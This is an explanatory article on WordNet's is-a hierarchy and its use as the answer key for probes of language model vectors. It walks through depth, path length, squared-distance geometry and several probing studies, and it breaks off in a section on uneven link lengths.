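# WordNet as ground truth for conceptual hierarchy in language model probing

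## What is WordNet, and how does its hierarchy become a target for a probe?

WordNet is a dictionary-like database of English in which lexicographers grouped words by meaning and linked the meanings to one another. The main link between nouns is "is a kind of". A dog is a kind of canine, a canine is a kind of carnivore, and the chain continues through "mammal" and "animal" to the most general entry, "entity". Programmers have long used WordNet to tell word senses apart and to estimate how similar two words are. It can also be used to study language models. A language model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training sets these numbers without anyone deciding what they stand for. To test whether the vectors encode anything like a hierarchy of concepts, researchers check whether distances between them can reproduce the distances between the same words in WordNet. WordNet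 is the ground truth for this test, so a model's score depends on WordNet as well as on the model.

### Who built WordNet, and how

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University started WordNet in 1985. According to *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993), they first wanted a tool for searching a dictionary by concept instead of alphabetically. The project grew into something closer to a large experiment, meant to test which theories about how people store vocabulary held for the whole common vocabulary. Psychologists had usually illustrated such theories with only fifty or a hundred words.

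WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. The word "board" belongs to one synset with "plank" and to another with "committee". A synset identifies its concept for someone who already knows English but does not explain it, and Miller and colleagues state explicitly that they intended it to do no more.

The lexicographers connected noun synsets with is-a links, each running from a hyponym (the more specific member) to its hypernym (the more general one). They treated one synset as a hyponym of another if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". They found candidates in ordinary dictionary definitions, which contain hypernyms. For example, a dictionary typically defines a tree as a plant, then lists the features that distinguish it from other plants: it is large, woody and perennial and has a distinct trunk. The lexicographer took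 "plant" from such a definition and entered a pointer from "tree" to the right sense of "plant", and software added the reverse pointer. Each link therefore records an editor's judgment about a definition, not a measured distance between the two concepts.

Early WordNet split its nouns among 25 separate hierarchies, headed by synsets such as "animal", "artifact", "person" and "feeling". Its builders considered putting a concept such as "entity" above them all, but decided that concepts this abstract carry little information and that people would hardly agree on words for them. The split also let different lexicographers edit different files. Later versions join all the nouns under "entity".

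The hierarchy also came with a claim about the mind. In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian reported that people confirm "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and take longer still to confirm "a canary has skin", as if they had to climb from "canary" to "bird" to "animal" to reach the more general facts. Later experiments produced timings that did not fit, and many psychologists dropped the idea. Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy but set the timings aside, suggesting that reaction times may reflect how people use words more than what the words mean. Their argument defends the hierarchy's shape, but they did not claim that the number of links between two words predicts people's behaviour, and a probe that uses this number as its answer key needs something closer to that claim.

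In 1993 WordNet's noun section held about 48,800 synsets. Version 3.0 holds 82,115, with 117,798 different noun strings, according to openSUSE's copy of the *wnstats* manual page. Princeton University's *Current Version* page dates the release of 3.0 to December 2006 and lists a version 3.1 that was then available only online. Princeton has since stopped developing the database. Its maintained successor is Open English Wordnet, a community project that started from Princeton's data and has released an edition every year since 2019. The latest edition it lists, the 2025 edition, is dated 31 December 2025 and comes in a version without proper nouns ("2025") and one with a curated set of them ("2025+").

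### Depth, path length and the two parents of "dog"

A probe can be trained to predict two numbers defined by the hierarchy. The depth of a synset is the number of is-a links between it and "entity". The path length between two synsets is the number of links on the shortest route between them.

"Cat" is an easy case because every synset on the way up to "entity" has exactly one parent. A public notebook, *nlpa nltk wordnet.ipynb*, prints the full chain of 13 links: cat, feline, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism, living thing, whole, object, physical entity, entity.

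"Dog" has two parents, "canine" and "domestic animal", and the documentation of NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for language processing, shows both branches. The chain through "canine" joins the one for "cat" at "carnivore" and reaches "entity" after 13 links. The chain through "domestic animal" goes straight to "animal" and reaches "entity" after 8. Both chains are correct because a dog is both kinds of thing. Izgorodin (2026), in *Semantic Level of Detail for Knowledge Graphs*, describes the noun hierarchy as a directed acyclic graph, which differs from a tree in that a member can have more than one parent. The links have a direction, and following them upwards never leads back to the starting point. Miller and colleagues knew that some nouns have two parents (a piano is both a musical instrument and a piece of furniture) and thought this rare among is-a links.

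"Dog" and "cat" are 4 links apart in WordNet, on a path that runs through "canine", "carnivore" and "feline". "Carnivore" is their lowest common ancestor, the most specific synset above both. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* shows this ancestor directly. It also gives the pair a similarity score of 0.2, which confirms the path length because NLTK computes the score as 1/(path length + 1). A second score on the same page, 2.028, gives the maximum depth of the noun hierarchy. Its formula is −ln(p/(2d)), where p is the number of synsets on the path (here five) and d is the maximum depth, so d is 19. The 1993 description put the usual limit at about a dozen levels.

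In a true tree, the path length between two synsets equals the sum of their depths minus twice the depth of their lowest common ancestor. "Dog" and "cat" are each 13 links below the root, and their lowest common ancestor, "carnivore", is 11 links below it, so the formula correctly gives 13 + 13 − 22 = 4. If someone has recorded the depth of "dog" as 8, the formula gives −1.

The second parent also bends the distances between "dog" and its own hypernyms. The counts below follow from the printed chains.

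| Hypernym | Links from "cat" | Links from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| carnivore | 2 | 2 |
| placental | 3 | 3 |
| mammal | 4 | 4 |
| vertebrate | 5 | 4 |
| chordate | 6 | 3 |
| animal | 7 | 2 |
| organism | 8 | 3 |
| entity | 13 | 8 |

For "cat", the link count rises steadily as the terms become more general, as expected. For "dog", it rises up to "mammal", levels off and then falls, because the path through "domestic animal" becomes the shorter one. The shortest path from "dog" to "vertebrate" goes up to "animal" and then back down two links, even though "vertebrate" is itself a hypernym of "dog". By this count, "dog" is as close to "animal" as it is to "carnivore".

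### What a probe is

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of words from a larger model's internal vectors. They keep the larger model fixed and train only the probe. If a very simple probe succeeds, the vectors probably already contained the property in an accessible form.

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the distance probe in 2019 to test whether a model's vectors reflect a sentence's parse tree, the tree of grammatical links between its words. Limisiewicz and Mareček applied the method to WordNet in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020). They ran sentences from a treebank of English web text through the language model BERT and trained probes on each of its 24 layers to recover WordNet distances between nouns and between verbs.

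The probe itself is one matrix, B. Write hᵢ and hⱼ for the vectors of two words and d(i, j) for the path length between them in WordNet. Training looks for the B that makes

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

hold as closely as possible over all the training pairs. In words: subtract one vector from the other, apply the linear map B to the difference, and square the length of the result. That number should come out at 4 for "dog" and "cat". The quantity that training reduces is the average absolute gap between the two sides. A companion, the depth probe, works on single words and looks for a B under which ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximates the depth of word i.

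Since B is linear, it can stretch, shrink or discard directions in the model's space, but it cannot bend the space. The probe is deliberately restricted in this way because a more flexible one might learn WordNet's hierarchy by itself, and researchers would then wrongly credit the model with it.

### Why the distance is squared

Three of the hyponyms of "dog" are "basenji", "corgi" and "dalmatian". Each breed is one link from "dog" and two links from each of the others. No arrangement of points can reproduce these numbers as ordinary straight-line distances. If two breeds are 2 apart and each is 1 from "dog", then "dog" must be exactly halfway between them. This puts "corgi" and "dalmatian" both directly opposite "basenji", at the same point, when they should be 2 apart.

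Squared distances avoid this difficulty. If "dog" is at the origin and each breed is one unit away along its own axis, every breed is at squared distance 1 from "dog", and by Pythagoras' theorem any two breeds are at squared distance 1 + 1 = 2.

The same construction works for a tree of any size. It assigns each link a unit vector perpendicular to all the others and places each synset at the sum of the link vectors on the path from the root. When one synset's position is subtracted from another's, the links they share cancel, leaving only those on the path between them. Each remaining link adds 1 to the squared length, so the squared distance exactly equals the path length. For "dog" (taken through "canine") and "cat", the 11 links from "entity" down to "carnivore" cancel and 4 remain, so the squared distance is 4. By the same argument, a synset's squared distance from the root equals its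 depth.

Squared distances can match path lengths in a tree exactly only if every pair of links is perpendicular. Two consecutive links of length 1 must have their ends at squared distance 2, so they meet at a right angle. Extending the argument one link at a time shows that all other pairs are perpendicular too.

One limit on a distance probe is the number of dimensions in the model's vectors. Fitting a tree of n synsets exactly takes n − 1 dimensions, because each link needs its own. The BERT vectors that Limisiewicz and Mareček probed have 1,024 dimensions, enough for a tree of at most 1,025 synsets, and WordNet's noun hierarchy has 82,115. On any large vocabulary, then, a distance probe can only approximate the hierarchy, and some of its error comes from geometry regardless of what the model has learned.

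To fit WordNet exactly, a probe must give every link in the noun hierarchy the same length. The step from "dog" to "canine" must be as long as the step from "physical entity" to "entity", whether or not the two narrow the meaning by a similar amount. The probe's matrix B can even out some differences by stretching the directions in which the model's steps are short, but the same matrix has to work for every word. Scoring by rank is a little more forgiving. Limisiewicz and Mareček report Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and true distances, so doubling every predicted distance would not change the score. Links that were too long in one domain and too short in another would still lower it, because pairs from the two domains would change places in the order.

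All of this holds for trees, but the noun hierarchy isn't one, because "dog" has two parents. The loop they form can make an exact fit impossible. "Canine" and "domestic animal" are each one link above "dog", so an undirected count puts them 2 links apart. But NLTK's path function only counts routes that climb from both synsets to a shared ancestor. The nearest one is "animal", 6 links above "canine" and 1 above "domestic animal", so the function returns 7. If a probe fits the two single links exactly, the vectors for "canine" and "domestic animal" are each at distance 1 from "dog". They can then be at most 2 apart, which is a squared distance of at most 4, so no matrix B could meet the target of 7 for the third pair, whatever the language model. It is worth checking how often such triples occur in a given set of test words before attributing the error to the model.

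### From a word to a target value

WordNet's distances are between synsets, but a language model has vectors for words in sentences, so researchers have to make several choices before they can assign a target value to a pair of words. A paper's headline figure seldom shows what they chose.

Researchers who look up a word in WordNet have to choose one of its senses. "Dog" belongs to eight synsets, seven of them nouns, and besides the animal these include a sausage, a scoundrel, a mechanical catch and a support for firewood. Limisiewicz and Mareček looked up each word by its dictionary form and correct part of speech, which rules out the verb "to dog" but leaves all seven nouns. Many studies would take the first synset listed, but a more careful option is to use texts in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. Of the 117,798 noun strings in version 3.0, 101,863 have only one sense.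 The other 15,935 average 2.79 senses each and include everyday words such as "dog".

The sense of a word that seems obvious can be the wrong one to look up. Miller and colleagues avoided making a word its own hyponym, so they entered "cat" as the general term and put the house cat below it in a separate synset, though they conceded that most people think of the house cat first. The 4 links between "dog" and "cat" are therefore measured from the general term. Someone who wants the synset for the pet has to look up "domestic cat".

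When a synset has several parents, researchers have to choose which route to measure. NLTK provides both a minimum and a maximum depth, 8 and 13 for "dog", and a depth probe needs one of them. Path length is usually measured along the shortest route, but that route can go above the lowest common ancestor, as it does between "dog" and "vertebrate". The definition of that ancestor has also changed between NLTK releases. NLTK now ranks candidates by their longest route to the root. The older rule, which ranks them by their shortest route, is still available as an option but is documented as giving strange results for some pairs.

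Measurements taken from the hierarchy also depend on the edition of WordNet. In the 1993 description, "animal" is two links below "entity", with "organism" in between. In the chains that NLTK prints, it is six links below, because the editors had inserted "living thing", "whole", "object" and "physical entity". This made every animal four links deeper, although it reflected no new knowledge about animals. The distances between animals stayed the same. Open English Wordnet also introduced a new verb hierarchy in its 2024 edition. Researchers may not notice which edition they are using, because it can depend on their software. NLTK's standard data are Princeton's version 3.0, while the quick-start instructions for a newer package called wn, on PyPI's *a Python library for wordnets* page, have users download Open English Wordnet 2025+.

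The last step is to get one vector per word. Language models process text in tokens, which are often pieces of words, and a rare name like "affenpinscher" is usually split into several. A common remedy is to average the vectors of the pieces, as Chen and Chin (2026) do in their work on grammar, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. Others keep only the last piece or drop such words altogether, but dropping them is likely to remove the rare and specific words near the bottom of the hierarchy. The problem is worse for entries of more than one word, such as "domestic animal" and "physical entity", which made up 44,100 of the 95,600 word forms in the 1993 database. A probe restricted to single-token words therefore leaves out some of the synsets whose links it counts.

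## What have probes trained on WordNet found?

Researchers have recovered part of WordNet's hierarchy from the vectors of quite different language models, including some older than BERT. How much they recover depends heavily on which words they test and what they train the probe to predict. For text models, correlations with WordNet's path lengths range from about 0.8 for words in the same sentence to 0.1–0.4 for nouns drawn from the whole hierarchy.

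### Nouns and verbs in the same sentence

On held-out sentences, Limisiewicz and Mareček's best distance probe on BERT reached a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with WordNet's path lengths, and their best depth probe reached 0.89. Both probes used the ordinary matrix B.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also introduced a variant that shows how many directions in BERT's space the probe needs. Any matrix B can be written as UDVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect the space and D stretches or shrinks it along its axes. U acts last and doesn't change a vector's length, so it drops out of the squared distance. The probe then consists of one rotation followed by one scaling factor per axis. The scores hardly change (0.80 for distance and 0.88 for depth), but each scaling factor shows how much its axis matters. After removing the axes whose factors had shrunk to practically zero, they needed 19 of BERT's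 1,024 dimensions for depth and 263 for distance. The information about distance was spread widely across those 263 dimensions, since removing a random half of them lowered the correlation only from about 0.81 to 0.72.

It seems unlikely that the probe was really picking up grammar, even though it was trained on sentences. WordNet distances were easiest to recover around BERT's sixth layer and parse trees around its seventeenth. When the researchers trained probes for both jointly on layer 16, the two probes selected no dimensions in common.

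The probe might also have memorised its answers. As a control, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained the same probes on randomly generated trees and scored them on the training data, where memorising would help most. The ordinary probe scored only 0.24 for distance and 0.21 for depth, so it has little capacity to memorise arbitrary trees.

The random trees do not rule out every shortcut, though. The researchers split their data by sentence, so the same noun can appear in both training and test sentences, with the same position in WordNet each time. A probe could therefore memorize the positions of common nouns one by one. If each sentence gets its own random tree, a word has no fixed position to memorize, so the control would not detect this shortcut.

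Another problem with the depth score is that it covers nouns and verbs together. WordNet's verb hierarchies are much shallower than its noun hierarchy, so a probe that could only tell nouns from verbs would still put many words in roughly the right order. This may partly explain why depth took so few dimensions. To avoid the same problem, *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) restricted its WordNet probe to nouns.

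### Rebuilding the hierarchy from yes-or-no answers

A probe can also predict whether one concept is a kind of another, which is a simpler target than distance. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, trained probes to do this on nine models. Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, while the other seven, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, give a word a different vector in each sentence. Direct and indirect hypernyms both counted as correct, so "canine", "domestic animal" and "animal" are all correct for "dog", and there is no need to choose one path through the hierarchy.

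The words came from WordNet's definitions, in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. This gave 34,371 synsets. For each test, the researchers took one synset, one of its hypernyms and one unrelated synset, and formed the six possible ordered pairs. Only one of the six is a "yes", because the relation holds in one direction. For example, a dog is a kind of animal but not the reverse. The test set excluded every concept used for training, along with its synonyms.

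The probes reached F1 scores between 0.77 (Word2Vec) and 0.84 (the smaller version of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. When random vectors replaced the real ones, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level, so the models' vectors must carry most of the information. The sentences may also have helped, since a vector for "plant" could come from the definition of "tree", which states the link between the two.

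Building a hierarchy from the probe's yes-or-no answers also requires choosing each concept's direct parent, because the probe can correctly accept both "dog" and "animal" as hypernyms of "poodle". Aspillaga and colleagues chose the parents by finding a minimum spanning arborescence. An arborescence is a tree with directed links in which one concept, the root, has no parent and every other concept has exactly one. Each possible link gets a weight, and the minimum arborescence is the one with the lowest total weight.

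In one version, the penalty for a link is 1 minus the probe's confidence in it. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "dog" as a hypernym of "poodle", 0.8 to "animal" as a hypernym of "dog" and 0.7 to "animal" as a hypernym of "poodle". The penalties are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Putting "poodle" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal" gives a total penalty of 0.3, while putting both directly under "animal" gives 0.5, so the method correctly picks the chain. This works because the probes tend to be more confident about close hypernyms than distant ones. A second version bases the penalty on how many ancestors and descendants two concepts appear to share.

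The arborescence rules out loops, which could form if each concept were simply assigned its highest-confidence parent. For example, "dog" could be assigned "canine" as its parent while "canine" was assigned "dog", leaving the pair cut off from every other concept. The researchers tried each concept as the root and kept the tree whose links had the highest total confidence.

The researchers rebuilt a part of WordNet with 46 concepts, none of them used in training, and counted the edits needed to make each result match WordNet. BERT did best, with an average of 49 edits over the two versions, and Word2Vec did worst, with 59. Even BERT's tree needed more than one edit per concept, although the researchers had picked the 46 to include easily recognisable relations. When they inspected the trees, they found the main categories in place but many of the finer links wrong. A probe can score fairly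 well on separate pairs and still produce a poor hierarchy, because one wrong link near the top misplaces everything below it.

The method could not have rebuilt WordNet exactly where a concept has two parents, because an arborescence allows only one. For "dog", the method has to drop the link to either "canine" or "domestic animal".

Aspillaga and colleagues used a small neural network as their probe because linear probes like Hewitt and Manning's had failed to recover WordNet's structure. They concluded that models do not store this information in a linear form. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 0.82 that Limisiewicz and Mareček got from a linear probe on one of the same models. Differences in test words may explain much of the discrepancy, since only one team kept training and test concepts strictly apart.

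### Steps at right angles

Kiho Park and colleagues tested a different geometric claim in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). They built vectors for whole concepts from the unembedding layer, the last step of a language model, which holds one vector for each token the model can produce. They claim that a child concept's vector equals its parent's vector plus a component perpendicular to the parent's. The vector for "bird", for example, would be the vector for "animal" plus a vector at a right angle to it.

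This resembles the exact construction of a tree with perpendicular links, but it asks for less. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖child‖² = ‖parent‖² + ‖added component‖²

so the squared length of the vectors grows at every step down the hierarchy. If every added component had length 1, the squared length would rise by 1 per link, as a depth probe requires. But the right angles remain whatever the lengths are. The claim could hold perfectly in a hierarchy where one link narrows the meaning ten times as much as another.

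The claim also doesn't constrain how siblings relate to each other. "Owl" and "robin" could add almost the same component to "bird", and each component would still be perpendicular to "bird". The two components would also have to be perpendicular to each other for "owl" and "robin" to be at a squared distance of 2. Evidence for the claim therefore supports WordNet's grouping of children under parents, but not counting links as a measure of distance.

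Word senses are a problem here too. The unembedding layer has one vector per token, so "dog" the animal and "dog" the sausage share a vector whatever the surrounding sentence.

### Path lengths across the noun hierarchy

Orhan and colleagues returned to path length in January 2026, this time with nouns from all over WordNet. They tested text models: Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two versions of Llama 2. They fed in each word on its own, so each had to stand for one synset, and they built a list of 35,352 word-synset pairs.

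This was difficult because a word can belong to many synsets. "Time" belongs to 15 by their count. They first looked for words that belong to only one synset and gave each synset its most distinctive word. This left many synsets whose words were all ambiguous. They deleted those that were leaves, meaning synsets with no hyponyms, because they reasoned that an ambiguous word without context should stand for its general sense. This removed 9,593 synsets. They also limited the list to words that occur in Librispeech, a collection of read-aloud books, so that they could compare text models with speech models.

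The held-out test set contained about 20% of every category, so it covered "mammal", "feeling" and the rest in proportion to their size. The linear probe projected each vector into 200 dimensions.

| Model | Parameters | Best correlation with path length |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.12 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.17 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.22 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.27 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.29 |
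| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.42 |

The paper calls these correlations Spearman in the main text but Pearson in the appendix, which lists them in full. Either way, the fit improves with model size and then levels off between the two Llama models. Both models date from 2023, so the plateau is weak evidence about today's much stronger systems.

The same kind of probe did far better on grammar, with correlations of 0.81 for the largest Pythia and 0.82 for the larger Llama. These are about twice the WordNet correlations, but they don't show that models represent sentence structure twice as well as conceptual hierarchy, because part of the gap comes from geometry. An exact fit needs one dimension per link, so the probe's 200 dimensions are plenty for the parse tree of a sentence but far too few for 35,352 synsets. An approximate fit can still put many distances in the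 right order, but nobody knows how high a correlation a perfect model could reach with 200 dimensions.

The speech models served as a control. Models trained only on recordings of music or environmental sounds scored between 0.04 and 0.08, even though they cannot have learned what English nouns mean. Speech models trained on English scored between 0.08 and 0.15, and one trained on French reached 0.13. Orhan and colleagues attribute most of these scores to similarities in how words sound. For example, "dog" and "hunting dog" are close together in WordNet and share a syllable.

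In writing, "dog" and "hunting dog" share a word, so text models could benefit in the same way. The researchers counter that the correlation peaks in the middle layers rather than at the input, where shared words should already make the vectors alike. This shows that the models' processing contributes to the correlation, but not how much of the 0.42 comes from overlapping names.

Orhan and colleagues also probed saved copies of a Pythia model from different stages of training and found that WordNet distances become recoverable gradually. They did not find that broad categories appear first and then split into finer ones, as earlier theoretical work on simple networks had predicted. In an analysis that appears to rest on a speech model, primates, rodents and carnivores did not separate from one another before dogs and cats did. The size of a category did not predict when it emerged.

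They have doubts about the target themselves, because there is little reason for a model to represent the distance between "dog" and "river" as accurately as that between "dog" and "cat". They also call the choice of shortest path "questionable". So they trained a second probe only to place directly linked synsets closer together than unlinked ones. This probe ranked true neighbours higher than the distance probe did, and its results showed the same trends with model size and training.

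### Chains of links

Using path length means assuming that links add up. If a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, then "robin" is two steps below "animal". Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, tested whether probes can follow such chains. Their data came from SemCor, 352 articles from the Brown Corpus of American English in which annotators have marked every content word with its WordNet sense. They compared fixed word vectors from fastText with representations from ModernBERT, Llama 3.1 (the 8-billion-parameter version), and LLaDA, a model of similar size to Llama that fills in masked words.

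The probe has to choose among six relations (hypernym, hyponym, whole, part, synonym and antonym) or decide that two words are unrelated. For each relation it learns a matrix W and scores a pair of words w and v as

score = e_wᵀ W e_v

where e_w and e_v are their vectors. The relation with the highest score wins. For a given word and relation, this amounts to drawing a flat boundary through the model's space and checking whether the right words lie on one side of it. The researchers kept training and test words apart, and they also discarded pairs from the same sentence, in case words that occur together give the relation away.

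As a control, the researchers trained identical probes on random vectors and subtracted those scores from the real ones. On hypernyms, this reduced Llama's F1 from 0.49 to 0.25, compared with 0.23 for ModernBERT and 0.12 for fastText. A probe with no information about the words could therefore achieve about half of Llama's original score. Llama did best at recognising unrelated pairs (0.46) and worst at synonyms (0.10).

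The synonym result matters for path length because words in the same synset are zero links apart, so they ought to be the easiest pairs. The probe may have misclassified close neighbours as hypernyms, so the result does not prove that synonyms' vectors are far apart. Orhan and colleagues kept only one word per synset, so they could not have run into this difficulty with synonyms.

To test chains of links, Cao and colleagues trained the probes on direct links alone and then tested them on hypernyms two to nine links away. With the control subtracted, Llama's score stayed above 0.10 up to six links, then declined and fell below zero at nine. The other models did worse at almost every distance. Earlier results were more encouraging, but they came from a probe whose training data included indirect pairs. According to Cao and colleagues, Lin and Ng (2022) found that when this probe, trained on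 BERT, got both links of a chain right, it also got the indirect pair right about 80% of the time.

A hypernym nine links up tends to be a very general word, so the decline over long chains could come from the number of links or from the vagueness of the words at the top. Cao and colleagues compare "gym" and "building", which are one link apart, with "gym" and "object", and suggest that sentences about objects offer few clues that a gym is one. Part of the decline may also come from the extra levels that WordNet's editors later added near the top of the hierarchy.

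### How each study turned WordNet into a target

The scores below are on different scales and should not be ranked against one another.

| Study | Choice of sense | Words with several parents | Words covered | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limisiewicz and Mareček | Looked up by dictionary form and part of speech; no rule given for ambiguous words | No rule given | Nouns and verbs in English web text | Correlation of 0.82 for distance, 0.89 for depth |
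| Aspillaga and colleagues | Senses marked by annotators | One hypernym picked at random; one parent each in the rebuilt tree | Concepts in WordNet's definitions | F1 of 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Orhan and colleagues | One word per synset; ambiguous leaf synsets deleted | Shortest path | Nouns that also occur in Librispeech | Correlation of 0.12 to 0.42 for text models |
| Cao and colleagues | Senses marked by annotators | Indirect pairs with more than one distance deleted | Single-word common nouns in the Brown Corpus | F1 of 0.25 above control for hypernyms (Llama) |

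A probing study can expose a fault in WordNet only if the test set includes the doubtful entries and the researchers report errors on them separately. Two of the four studies removed difficult cases first. Orhan and colleagues describe some of WordNet's synsets as "over-precise", and one would expect to find such entries among the ambiguous leaves they deleted. Deleting them makes sense when a word has no context, but it means we can learn little from the 0.42 about WordNet's finest distinctions.

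Cao and colleagues deleted about 5% of their indirect pairs because WordNet lists more than one distance between the two words. For example, "dog" is 2 links from "animal" through "domestic animal" and 7 through "canine". Link counts are most doubtful for these pairs, and testing a model on them might have shown which count, if either, its behaviour matches. The study also left out names and entries of more than one word.

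Limisiewicz and Mareček mention no such deletions, so faulty entries probably did reach their test set. But they report only averages over whole sentences, so a badly built part of WordNet would show up only as a lower average. Cao and colleagues point out that it is also unclear which sense Limisiewicz and Mareček assigned to an ambiguous word. An error might therefore come from the wrong sense rather than a wrong link.

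### Errors by domain and by depth

Only Aspillaga and colleagues break errors down by domain in enough detail to show where models and WordNet disagree. They list average F1 scores for 22 overlapping categories. The selection below uses the larger version of each model where there were two.

| Category | Word2Vec | GPT-2 | T5 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
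| Social group | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Animal | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Person | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Substance | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Taxonomic group | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Genus | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Most categories score between 0.7 and 0.85. The exception is taxonomic groups (biological families and genera), where scores drop sharply for GPT-2 and BERT but remain fairly good for Word2Vec and T5. After reading some of the sentences, the researchers suggested that the context misleads the models, since another concept would often fit there just as well.

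Part of the problem may be WordNet's own classification, which places a genus under "group", far from the animals or plants that belong to it. A model that places the name of the dog genus, *Canis*, near "dog" has learned a real relationship but is still marked wrong. The F1 scores alone are not enough to decide between these explanations, but they help locate the errors, which a single overall score could not.

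The same study reports errors by depth, measured from 0% at the root to 100% at the leaves. For most models, F1 fell as concepts became more specific. The researchers suggest that general concepts are easier because they appear in more varied contexts, since a sentence about a chihuahua is also about a dog and an animal. The distance between concepts also had a strong effect. Pairs such as "chihuahua" and "dog" were considerably easier than "chihuahua" and "entity", which agrees with the later decline that Cao and colleagues found on long chains.

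Both of these breakdowns come from probes that predict whether a relation holds. The two studies that trained probes on path length do not report how the error varies by domain or depth. Orhan and colleagues come closest, having separately tested how well a word's nearest neighbours reveal its category. An English speech model beat the control models on 167 of 187 large categories, but this test measures category membership, not path length. A correlation of 0.42 could therefore come from a rough fit everywhere, or from a close fit in some domains and almost none in others.

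## Does one link in WordNet mean the same everywhere?

A probe trained on path length has to treat every is-a link as one unit, whether the link joins "corgi" to "dog" or "organism" to "living thing". In 1995, the computational linguist Philip Resnik argued that a uniform link length cannot account for how much the meaning of a link varies, as Yang and Yin (2022) recount in *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*. Two of his examples came from WordNet. "Rabbit ears", an indoor antenna with two rods, was one link below "television antenna", which is a small step. "Phytoplankton" was also just one link below "living thing", a much larger step that skips many biological categories in between.

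Resnik was writing about similarity scores, long before language model probing. His objection also applies to probing because the same link counts serve as the probe's target.

### How uneven the hierarchy is

The depths of a few ordinary words give a first impression. The counts are for version 3.0.

| Word | The next four hypernyms | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| dog | canine, carnivore, placental, mammal | 13 (8 through "domestic animal") |
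| oak | tree, woody plant, vascular plant, plant | 10 |
| chair | seat, furniture, furnishing, instrumentality | 9 |
| joy | emotion, feeling, state, attribute | 6 |
| coast | shore, geological formation, object, physical entity | 5 |

"Joy" has less than half the depth of "dog" in WordNet, though it isn't a vaguer idea in any obvious sense. Much of the extra depth comes from scientific ranks such as "placental" and "chordate", and no comparable science exists for furniture or feelings. Miller and colleagues also noticed this pattern, reporting that hierarchies of artifacts sometimes go six or seven levels deep, while those of persons go about three or four.

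Branching is even more uneven. Wang and Hirst (2011), in *Refining the Notions of Depth and Density in WordNet-based Semantic Similarity Measures*, found that more than 90% of noun synsets have a density of 3 or less, while a few exceed 400. They define density as the number of siblings, but the 90% figure fits a count of hyponyms better, because under a sibling count every synset in a group of 400 siblings would have the same high value. Density can also drop over a single link. "Piano" has a density of 15 under "percussion instrument", but "grand piano" and "upright piano", one link further down, have only 3.

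Artifacts that are sold together can also be at quite different depths in WordNet. Raeesi, Morid and Shajari (2014), in *Trust Evaluation Using an Improved Context Similarity Measurement*, wanted to estimate how far a buyer's trust in a seller of one product should extend to another product. They found "mouse", "keyboard" and "laptop" at different depths and decided that WordNet's link counts would mislead them. Part of their complaint is specific to their purpose, because shops group goods by use and WordNet groups them by kind. But they also complain that WordNet divides some branches more finely than others, which applies whatever the purpose.

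The clearest figures come from computer vision, where ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes its labels from WordNet. In *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition*, Park, Wang and Yu (2025) needed levels that meant the same thing in every branch, because they wanted a classifier to name an object at every level from general to specific. They found that the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes are 5 to 19 levels deep and that 30% have more than one valid path.

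To show the consequences, Park and colleagues trained classifiers on the mammals using WordNet's unmodified hierarchy, where paths run from 5 to 10 levels. They put all the most specific classes at level 10 and left gaps in shorter paths. Level 10 then had 120 classes, level 9 had 3 and level 8 had 15. "Hound" was on the same level as "sporting dog" instead of "spaniel", while "spaniel" and "English toy spaniel" shared level 8 even though one is a kind of the other. An existing classifier was right 63.5% of the time at level 10 and 78.0% at level 8, but never at level 9. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the sparse classes at level 9 and to the classifier having to predict a level-9 class even for animals without one.

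They concluded that the hierarchy was unsuitable for their task and rebuilt it. They removed very abstract synsets such as "entity" and "whole", cut chains in which each class had only one child, and arranged the rest in three levels with 20, 127 and 505 classes. The top level holds everyday categories such as "dog" and "vehicle". The rebuilt hierarchy leaves out nearly half of the original 1,000 classes.

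*BREEDS* (2020), a set of tests for image classifiers, also reworked the hierarchy by hand. It put "dog" on the same level as "cat" and "flower", although WordNet's dog subtree is much larger, and gave every class a single parent. The paper points out that WordNet is a hierarchy of word meanings, not objects, so neither rebuilding shows that its individual links are wrong. But a depth probe compares levels across branches much as these classifiers do.

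### From "dog" to "mammal" and from "chair" to "furniture"

In WordNet, "dog" is 4 links below "mammal" and "chair" is 2 links below "furniture", though both pairs connect an everyday word to a familiar broader category. The counts differ because the lexicographers put "canine", "carnivore" and "placental" between the first pair and only "seat" between the second. In *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, Kaplan and Schubert (2001) also note that "mammal" connects to "dog" only through intervening words, and they warn that WordNet was not designed as the kind of type hierarchy that AI systems use.

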